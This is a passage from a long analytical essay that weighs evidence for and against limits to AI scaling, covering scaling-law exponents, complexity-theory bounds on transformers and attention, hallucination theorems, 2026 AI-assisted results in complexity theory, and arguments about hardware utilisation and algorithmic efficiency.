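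The researchers first worked out the minimum computation that a lower error rate should require in theory. Statistics implies that cutting the error by a factor of k takes at least k² times the data. A network with more parameters than data points has to grow along with the data, and training computation is proportional to parameters times data, so it rises at least as k⁴. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it rose with about the ninth power of k, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. The ninth power corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.11, close to the figures for language models even though the task is quite different. Few papers reported their operation counts, so the researchers made a second estimate from the hardware and running time. That gave powers of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for three of the other tasks.

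A year later, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) put a date on the projection in a magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. Extrapolating from recent gains, they estimated that the ImageNet error would fall to 5% by 2025. Training the model would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Their history of the field made the warning more credible. Between 2012 and 2018, the error on ImageNet halved while computation rose more than a thousandfold. Better hardware accounted for only a factor of six, and the rest came from using more chips or running them longer, which costs more money.

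The $100 billion figure is much less certain than it looks. Cutting the error from its 2020 level of 11.5% to 5% would take about 1,800 times as much computation at the ninth power, which would raise a training cost of about $1 million to roughly $2 billion. The published projection uses a factor of 100,000, which matches the steeper power of 14. The 2020 paper also fitted an exponential curve that described the data about as well, and on that curve the same model would cost $10¹⁹, or 100 million times the $100 billion figure.

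Nobody trained a $100 billion image classifier, and published ImageNet errors remained above 5% at the end of 2025. This doesn't refute Thompson and colleagues, who expected researchers to find cheaper methods or abandon the problem long before spending that much. It doesn't confirm their curve either, because most of the field's money went to language models instead, and some ImageNet labels are wrong, so part of the remaining error is a minimum that their formula didn't include.

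Their judgement of the alternatives proved less accurate. They thought the promise of training a single system on varied data and reusing it for many tasks was "far from being realized" because image classifiers failed when objects appeared in unfamiliar poses. Large general-purpose models soon did much of what they had doubted. Their data also implied that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation. Epoch AI later estimated a threefold gain each year, which compounds to a factor of 27 over three years. They were right that one method on one benchmark was becoming very expensive to improve, but the field wasn't confined to either.

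### The Stanford panel

The latest prominent version of the argument comes from AI100, a Stanford programme that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, chaired the 12-member panel that reported in November 2026. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that the approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel also judges that AI "is not yet paying its way", and expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

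These are mainly claims about supply and money. Constantin doesn't estimate how much data remains or the price at which compute becomes too expensive, so the panel's view on these points counts as informed opinion. Wooldridge's colleagues on the panel included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker, who know the subject well. But compute can be too expensive for most organisations and still be worth buying for a few. Longer reasoning also uses more inference compute, so the forecast is partly that labs will scale that instead.

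The 2026 edition of the AI Index, the same Stanford institute's yearly collection of data on the field, gives a different impression of the results so far. Stanford HAI (2026) summarises it as finding that capabilities are advancing quickly. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models now beat human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the score rose from 60% to nearly 100%.

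That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that task errors follow the loss. With an exponent of 0.1, cutting the failure rate tenfold, from 40% to 4%, would have taken ten billion times the resources, and no lab had an increase close to that. The faults come from public projects, so some models may have seen the solutions in training, and the score may overstate their skill. Even after a large correction for this, the improvement took far fewer resources than the exponent implies. However, the panel's forecast concerns the next phase, and past gains can't show whether more reasoning will be as productive as more pretraining was.

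### Returns on longer reasoning

Ord doubts that the newer kinds of scaling escape the problem. In his Forethought essay, he examines a chart that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. Plotted against computation on a logarithmic axis, accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose roughly in a straight line. This was true both for the computation used in reinforcement learning and for the computation used on each answer. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the computation by the same factor. Ord writes that needing exponentially more computation for linear gains is typical of brute-force methods that try every possibility.

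The shape of such a chart depends partly on the test. If the problems range evenly from ones that need a little computation to ones that need a thousand times as much, a system that solves each problem once it has enough computation will produce a straight line. That line reflects how difficulty is spread across the test, and a different test would give a different curve, so the chart can't establish a general law of returns. It does show that hard problems can need far more computation than easy ones.

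Reinforcement learning has a handicap that doesn't depend on the choice of test. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. As tasks get longer, getting that bit takes more computation. Labs could multiply this kind of training many times at first because it used a small share of the total computation. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies the whole project's computation several times. But knowing whether a proof works can be more useful than many hints about word choice. The rapid growth in METR's time horizon also came while labs were expanding reinforcement learning, so the poor information rate hasn't prevented large gains so far.

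Ord has also tried to explain why agents fail at long tasks. Ord proposes that they have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need, which gives

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

for a task of human length t and a time horizon h. A model with a horizon of two hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 39 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two minutes. This makes high reliability look very demanding. But the gap between the 50% and 99% lengths is a factor of 69, or about six doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the formula held, the 99% length would reach today's 50% length in about 22 months. That is a delay, and a much milder conclusion than Coveney and Succi's.

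However, the formula fails on individual tasks. It implies that a model should pass all six of METR's runs on only one in 64 horizon-length tasks, and fail all six just as rarely. GPT-5 passed all six on about a third of such tasks and failed all six on about another third. Some tasks therefore seem to have required something the model couldn't do at all, and its failures were not mostly random slips that could happen on any task.

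### Abilities that scale might not supply

Several well-known researchers think the main problem with scaling is the abilities that models still lack, more than the compute needed to lower the loss. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to make scaling its strategy, said in a podcast interview in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He thought models generalise much worse than people do, and that a hundred times more scale would not transform them. In September 2025 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objected on the same podcast that language models learn to imitate what people write, without learning from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton does not object to using more computation, and his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is a standard argument for general methods that benefit from it.

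Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the results of the system's actions, and that training on text alone won't produce a good one. Succi and colleagues also recommend world models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised a related doubt in a 2022 essay, which he quotes in Fortune (2025). He questioned whether the measures that improve with scale capture what matters.

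The best evidence for this view is the amount of data the models need. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words before adulthood. Ord points to the human mind as proof that more efficient learning is possible. But a system that learns a thousand times less efficiently can still acquire an ability if enough data or practice exists. The argument is strongest for tasks that offer little practice, such as research projects that take months and produce no clear score.

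Some failures that look like a lack of ability come from a lack of information. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed, because the available context leaves several answers possible. More context, such as the right retrieved document, can raise the ceiling, but not past the limit set by ambiguity in the task itself. A larger model can't tell which of two meanings a user intended if nothing in the request distinguishes them, and neither could a person with the same request, so this limit on scale isn't specific to machines.

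Recent mathematical results from these models count heavily against the stronger claim that they can only recombine what people have written, because a new proof has to be correct and can't be copied from the training text. The results are less of a problem for Sutskever, since reinforcement learning and long written reasoning were themselves products of research. The results also come from a field where a program can often check the answer. Outside such fields, the critics have better evidence, such as the much shorter time horizons that METR measured on visual computer use.

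A shorter horizon can mean that an ability is missing or only that it is arriving later. If the horizon in the weaker area doubled every 3.6 months, as software's has, it would make up METR's gap of 40 to 100 times and reach software's current level in roughly 19 to 24 months. If it stayed nearly flat while software horizons kept growing, LeCun and Sutton would have a much stronger case. If Sutskever is right, the next step is harder to forecast than either outcome, because no scaling law predicts when someone will have the necessary idea.

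## The case that theorems bound what these models can do

Scaling up might still give models an ability they lack today, unless someone proves that no such model can have it. Theorists have published several results that appear to prove such limits. Each one concerns a simplified mathematical version of a transformer or of learning, and many rest on unproven assumptions. The simplification matters greatly because a real system can write notes, run programs, check its work and decline to answer.

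### A fixed number of steps for each token

Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a longer prompt makes its computation wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, studied transformers that store each number in log n bits, up to a constant factor, where n is the length of the prompt. For 128,000 tokens, log n is about 17, close to the 16-bit numbers in common use. They showed that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce whatever such a transformer computes in one pass. The circuit has AND, OR and NOT gates plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, and its size grows no faster than some power of n. Theorists call the problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

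The limit matters only for tasks outside TC⁰. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows much more slowly than the input. They assume that some problems an ordinary program can solve quickly are serial in this sense, which theorists widely believe but have not proved.

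One of their examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. A cell is off in the next row if it and its right-hand neighbour are both off now, or if it and both neighbours are on now. Otherwise it is on. Starting from 00001, with everything outside the row off, the next rows are 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. The task is to say whether a particular cell will be on after N rows.

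Computing N rows of Rule 110 directly can take N² cell updates, or a million for 1,000 rows. A machine can do all the updates in one row at the same time, but it must finish each row before starting the next. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so a general way to skip most of the rows would also speed up every other problem that programs solve in reasonable time.

A layer can skip a few rows by using a lookup table. A cell's state ten rows later depends on 21 cells in the current row, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, gives that state in one step. Skipping 20 rows requires a table with 2⁴¹ entries, about two trillion. Extra width can therefore replace depth, but the width needed grows exponentially with the number of rows skipped.

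Written reasoning removes the limit. Each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers, so 1,000 tokens of notes bring 1,000 times as many consecutive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a later paper that a transformer with enough of these steps can solve any problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a power of the input's length. This may still be slow. An 8-billion-parameter model needs at least 4.8 milliseconds per token on an H100, so writing out a million cells would take at least 80 minutes. Writing and running a ten-line program instead would take about a second.

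Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning, planning and simulation need more serial computation, and that adding parallel computation alone will not be enough. They cite experiments on mathematics problems in which one long chain of reasoning beat a vote among several short ones that used the same total number of tokens. They also prove that repeating a computation is not always enough. A diffusion model refines a whole answer over many rounds, but under their conditions it stays within TC⁰ however many rounds it runs, as long as the network doing the refining is in TC⁰.

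This argument is about which kind of computation to scale, and it gives no reason to expect scaling to stop. But it makes more important the memory bandwidth that already limits the speed of written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also point out that their results concern the hardest cases. A parallel method may handle most cases that come up in practice, or find a good enough approximate answer.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit without any unproved assumption in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, but only for a single layer. Their task is to combine two lookups, such as finding someone's grandmother from a list of who is whose mother. Attention units can pass only so many bits to the token where the answer has to appear. With H units that each pass on d numbers of p bits, the layer must sometimes fail if

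$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

where n is the number of people. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 units, and each passes on 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number the left side is about 200,000, so the theorem starts to apply at about 14,000 people.

A second layer removes this limit, because the first layer can find the mother and the second can find the mother's mother. Chen, Peng and Wu later proved a version for any fixed number of layers, in which a long enough chain of lookups requires a very wide model. But a model that writes down each name as it goes gets a fresh pass for every lookup. These theorems are therefore a good reason to expect mistakes from a deployed system when it has to answer a many-step question at once, but not when it can write out the steps.

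### Whether attention must take quadratic time

Other theorems concern the cost of attention. Each token has a query q, a key k and a value v, all of them lists of numbers, and attention gives token i a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}$$

The direct method of computing attention compares every query with every key, which takes n² comparisons for n tokens, so a document ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

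Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde showed in 2022 that if a conjecture called the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can compute attention much faster than quadratic time in general, even approximately. Alman and Song found in 2023 that the difficulty depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026), nearly linear time is enough when these numbers stay well below the square root of log n, where n is the number of tokens. Once they reach about that size, attention can concentrate sharply on a few tokens, and the quadratic bound applies.

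The conjecture is about k-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each mentioning at most k variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the time needed must grow as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, even when k is 3. Under the strong version (SETH), as k increases, the growth rate of the best possible method gets arbitrarily close to that of trying every combination.

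A problem called Orthogonal Vectors connects SETH to attention. Given two lists, each with N strings of zeros and ones, the task is to find a string from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. To turn k-SAT into this problem, the n variables are split into two halves, and each half produces one list. Every setting of a half becomes a string with a 1 for each condition that the setting leaves unsatisfied. If a string from each list have no 1 in common, their settings together satisfy every condition. Each list has 2^(n/2) strings, so a method that took N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, and SETH would be false. Attention can search the lists if one supplies the queries and the other the keys, with the numbers scaled so that a matching pair dominates the average.

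SETH is in fact false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm for k-SAT, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of it ten days earlier, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the time for OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

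$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. That refutes both hypotheses.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a small example. The conditions "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" have five solutions together, but because they share x₂, we can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The method introduces a number T that gradually replaces x₂ with x₃ in the second condition. At T = 1 the conditions share no variables, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The count is linear in T with slope −2, so it must be 5 at T = 0, which is the original problem. Larger problems give a more complicated curve, which the method reconstructs from the counts at values of T where the problem splits into small groups.

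The algorithm has no practical use. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof for problems with a bounded number of conditions per variable, and found that it guarantees an improvement on exhaustive search only when the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in today's SAT software.

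Refuting SETH also does not give a faster way to compute attention. The proof of the quadratic bound relies on the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors, and that problem may still be hard. A fast method for Orthogonal Vectors would give one for k-SAT, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that nobody knows how to turn a fast method for k-SAT into one for Orthogonal Vectors. The bound therefore still holds if Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly quadratic time, but SETH no longer supports that assumption.

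Chukhin has replaced a little of this support with an unconditional proof that any fixed-depth circuit of AND and OR gates needs nearly n² gates to solve Orthogonal Vectors on strings of moderate length. Ordinary programs are not restricted to such circuits, so the proof does not rule out a faster program.

Huang and Chen have found a faster algorithm for attention when the queries and keys are short. With two or three numbers in each, it takes nearly linear time, and with d numbers the time grows roughly as

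$$n^{\,2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)}$$

For d = 128, as in GPT-3, the exponent is about 1.97. At a million tokens, that reduces the computation by a factor of 1.5 compared with the quadratic method, but the logarithmic factors the formula leaves out would probably cancel that reduction.

Even a proved quadratic bound would apply only to full attention computed accurately on the worst inputs. Some approximate methods already run faster when the numbers are small or the data have a helpful structure, and a lab can train a model that uses full attention in only some of its layers. Doing so could make the model worse at some tasks. Alman and Yu have shown that, under the same kind of assumption, tasks such as finding the two most similar documents in a collection take nearly quadratic time with any architecture. For most uses, the bound helps explain why long documents are expensive to process,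 and it affects budgets more than what models can learn to do.

### Errors that no model can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that language models will always make things up. They use a function f to represent the correct answer to every question, and define a hallucination as any answer that differs from f's. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then chooses f so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A slightly more elaborate choice of f makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

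The proof is correct, but it applies to every computer program, including calculators and databases. Xu and colleagues choose f to disagree with the models, so the theorem can't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine or tax law. Their definition also counts abstaining as hallucinating. A program that looks up answers in a verified table, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know, would count as hallucinating constantly even though it never misleads anyone.

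*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), is more useful because it estimates how often errors should occur. It shows that a model's error rate in producing valid statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging whether a given statement is valid. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't judge statements about them unless it has seen those facts often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

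That estimate covers models that always answer and whose probabilities match the training text fairly well, as pretraining encourages. Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can teach a model to abstain. They blame tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right beats leaving the question blank. They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that a model with probability p of being right expects to score

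$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. With t set to 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model scores best by answering only when its confidence is above 75%.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper shows how much abstaining can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini almost never abstained and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Its share of correct answers was no higher than o4-mini's, but it made about a third as many errors. Abstaining helps less when someone needs the task done, because not answering is still a failure.

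*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that a transformer must fail at any task that needs more operations than the model performs before it produces the next token. For an input of N tokens, the number of operations it performs is proportional to N² times the model's width. The paper also concludes that an agent built on a transformer can't check other systems' answers to such tasks.

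The premise is roughly right for one token, but a 1,000-token answer allows 1,000 times as many operations. One of the paper's examples also fits within the budget for a single token. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but writing both out in the prompt takes 2n² numbers. The prompt length N is therefore at least 2n², and the budget of N² operations is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³.

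Varin and Vishal Sikka argue that writing out its reasoning doesn't give a model enough extra computation to escape the limit, because the reasoning is too short. This is fair for problems that need exponentially more computation as they grow, such as confirming that a route through many cities is the shortest possible, which no known program can do quickly for every map. Even so, by 2006 specialised software had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, and a language model can call such software. Vishal Sikka told *Wired* that components built around a model can overcome the limit.

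A reliable checker changes the conclusion even more than abstaining does. The model that found Anthropic's k-SAT algorithm could make any number of mistakes in its 14 million tokens, as long as the final argument was right. Anthropic confirmed the result in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Szeider did this for OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it states the intended result, with a slightly weaker time bound. The theorems about error matter more in practice where nobody has a checker as good as Lean.

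### Whether anyone can learn human-like thinking from data

The most ambitious impossibility claim comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that no practical method can produce human-like cognition by learning from data, even with perfect data and hardware far beyond today's.

In their setting, a learner can draw as many examples as it has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The learner must then output a program, within a size limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. They prove that any efficient method for doing this could be used, with the help of random choices, to solve every problem in NP efficiently. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it includes k-SAT and thousands of others that nobody can solve quickly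 in general. Almost all theorists believe no such method exists. Since the learner only has to do slightly better than chance, the result seems to rule out even a crude imitation of a person.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), points out that the proof wrongly treats human behaviour as though it could follow any distribution that a program can sample from. The proof establishes that every efficient learner fails on some of these distributions, but it doesn't show that the particular distribution of human behaviour is one of them. If the assumption were harmless, the same argument would prove that no practical method can learn to read handwritten digits better than chance, which neural networks learned to do in the 1980s and 1990s.

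Guerzhoy doubts that a small correction could fix the proof. A corrected proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for the fact that a given learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. A system that fails on most conceivable data can still succeed on the data people produce, if that data contains the patterns it learns easily.

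Blum and Rivest proved a similar theorem in 1988. They showed that deciding whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. Researchers have since trained networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, because they need a good fit to real data, not a perfect fit to arbitrary data. The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues therefore gives almost no evidence about when, or whether, learning from human data will stop working.

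### Believed barriers in 2026

Several of these arguments depend on conjectures that theorists believed for decades without proof. In 2026, AI systems and human researchers settled an unusual number of such conjectures, and the results give some idea of how much to trust those still open.

| Belief at the start of 2026 | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|
| k-SAT takes exponential time (ETH, SETH) | False |
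| Finding three of n integers that add up to zero (3SUM) takes about n² steps | False |
| Multiplying integers and computing the Fourier transform take n log n steps | False |
| The permanent of a matrix has no small formula-like circuit (VP ≠ VNP) | True |
| Quantum computers have no huge advantage on most random inputs, for yes-or-no questions | True |
| Certain approximate solutions are as hard to find as exact ones (Unique Games Conjecture) | True |
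| Some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve (P ≠ NP) | Open |

Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM conjecture with an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps, as Chukhin reports. Even for a billion integers, that is less than 2% fewer steps than n^2, before counting any overhead. OpenAI's October algorithms for multiplication and the Fourier transform, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), also beat n log n only very slightly. In November, OpenAI improved the Fourier result to about n times the square root of log n and proved that no method of the standard kind can do better. For a million numbers, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most about 4.5.

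Of the conjectures that held, the two with the most detailed accounts both concern much larger gaps. The first, VP ≠ VNP, compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on 23 November that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any power, except in one special kind of arithmetic. The second is a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Its proof rules out one type of quantum speed-up that most experts had not expected to exist, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

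Most of the beliefs that failed held that nobody could improve at all on the form of the best known running time. Weaker versions of them have not been refuted. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many results based on ETH survive in weaker form if k-SAT takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1. For example, ETH implied that finding a closed tour through every point of a flat network takes about 2^√n steps. The weaker assumption implies that it takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1/2. Stearns and Hunt proposed this assumption in 1990, and the new algorithms are consistent with it, but it is also unproved. Brunner and colleagues discuss what to use if it fails.

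The reasons for believing the exact versions were not very strong. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published his notes from two years earlier on why he thought 3SUM was hard. His main reason was that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed. He wished 3SUM had a theorem like the one that supports the belief that P ≠ NP, which shows that a fast method for SAT would make every problem in NP easy. Failed attempts are weaker evidence now that AI systems can search for methods nobody had thought to try. They are still some evidence, since OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it worked on for the October release, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

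That low success rate also means the table is not a fair sample. It contains only conjectures that someone managed to settle, and a conjecture that is false by a small margin may be easier to settle than a true one. The table therefore doesn't show that half of all believed limits are wrong.

Experts did not predict when these results would come. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. He was right for ten years. Then, within a month, SETH turned out to be false and the Unique Games Conjecture true. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell only from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. These small changes seem about right, because ETH could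 fail by as little as it did without making any of the hard problems in NP easy.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in deep learning, gave the opposite surprise. Many theorists expected that multiplying two n × n tables could eventually take only about n² steps. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that the best known exponent fell from 2.37117 in August to 2.25 in October, and that a proof in November showed 2.25 to be optimal. Gasarch had never considered that anyone might prove such a limit. Neither result affects current chips, which mostly use the ordinary n³ method because it has far less overhead at practical sizes.

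The limit on what a transformer can do in one pass depends on the belief that shallow circuits are much less powerful than ordinary programs. Beliefs of this kind held up well in 2026, so the limit deserves considerable trust, though models can already get around it by writing out their reasoning. The quadratic bound on attention depends on an exact power, as the 3SUM conjecture did, so nobody should be confident that it will last. If it fails by a margin similar to 3SUM's, the cost of running a model will hardly change.

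## The case that much room remains

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers's essay within about a week, in December 2025. Fu leads the kernels team at Together AI, a company that runs models for customers. Kernels are the small programs that carry out each piece of a network's arithmetic on a GPU. According to Together AI's summary of his post, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, Fu accepts that hardware constraints are real but thinks today's systems are far from reaching them, because most of the chips' speed goes unused.

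### How much speed the chips have left

Fu says training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% utilisation, and models answering questions often achieve less than 10%. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published enough about V3 to check the first figure. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is 17% of the chip's peak for 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for most of its arithmetic, but 35% of its peak for 16-bit numbers. A lab that switches to shorter numbers can therefore train faster while its reported utilisation falls.

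The useful computation in a training run is a simple product:

$$\text{useful FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would cut a 100-day run to 50 days. With the exponent of about a sixth from the Chinchilla study, doubling the computation lowers the reducible error by 11%. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a doubling equals six months of growth. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so even perfect kernels could make a run that starts at 20% only five times as fast, which equals about 14 months of growth. A service that answers questions at 5% utilisation could become at most 20 times as fast.

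Some of that speed is out of reach for the reason Dettmers gives. An H100 generating text for a single user can have a utilisation as low as 0.3%, and no kernel can raise its memory bandwidth. Fu and Dettmers are largely describing the same idle circuits, but they disagree about how much of the idle time software can remove.

Fu's own work suggests that it can remove a lot. In 2022 he helped develop FlashAttention, a kernel for attention. The older method built a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, wrote it to main memory and then read it back. FlashAttention computes the same result but works through the table in blocks that fit in the chip's own memory, so it never stores the whole table. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast with it.

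He also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that pretraining a 405-billion-parameter model was 1.9 times as fast in its 4-bit format as in 8-bit, and that generating text was up to three times as fast. Converting the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to the format changed its scores on three benchmarks by only one or two points. These are a vendor's figures, and the results depend on which 4-bit format is used. With a rival format, a model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss. If both formats ran equally fast, the extra tokens would cut a 1.9-fold gain to 1.4-fold. Dettmers also counts the switch to 4-bit among the gains that engineers can make only once.

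Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, goes much further than Fu. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together turns many twofold gains into a hundredfold one. DeepSeek, for example, designed its models for a particular generation of Nvidia chips. The limit on utilisation doesn't apply to all of these gains, because changing the model can also reduce the number of operations it needs. But a hundredfold gain takes nearly seven separate doublings, and gains from better use of the same memory often overlap.

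Fu's other main argument is that models lag behind the available hardware. The models of late 2025 had trained on older chips, and the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest ones had yet to appear. He would have expected the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from February 2026, especially if gw is right that the company had resumed scaling up after a pause. More hardware has followed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts 48,000 racks of Nvidia's two latest designs sold by mid-2026, which at 72 GPUs each is about 3.5 million GPUs. The models of any given month therefore understate what existing chips can do, though this lag adds to progress only while companies keep buying chips.

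### Better algorithms in place of better chips

Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms triple effective compute each year. If that continued for five years, effective compute would grow 243-fold, even with today's chips and budgets. But progress would probably slow if chips and budgets stopped growing, because researchers need chips to train the models that test new algorithms.

OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* describes this progress as the removal of waste. If a new version of an algorithm achieves the same result with a tenth of the computation, then 90% of the earlier computation was unnecessary, and after a second tenfold improvement, 99% of the original was. This is true by definition, but only in hindsight, and it doesn't show how much waste is left, because nobody knows the least computation that a given ability requires.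 Dettmers doesn't know that minimum either when he calls the transformer close to optimal. Yet on The MAD Podcast, he and Fu discussed architectures beyond the classic transformer as something to watch in 2026, including state-space models, which carry forward a summary of fixed size instead of consulting every earlier token.

Prices show the combined effect of better chips, algorithms and kernels. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, with declines of 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for 30 cents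 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

That example is steeper than the average because the cost of reaching a score falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin. Cheaper hardware explains little of the total. They estimate that the cost of reaching a score falls six times as fast as the cost of computation, which implies a fall of about 1.5-fold a year for computation and leaves a factor of more than eight for everything else.

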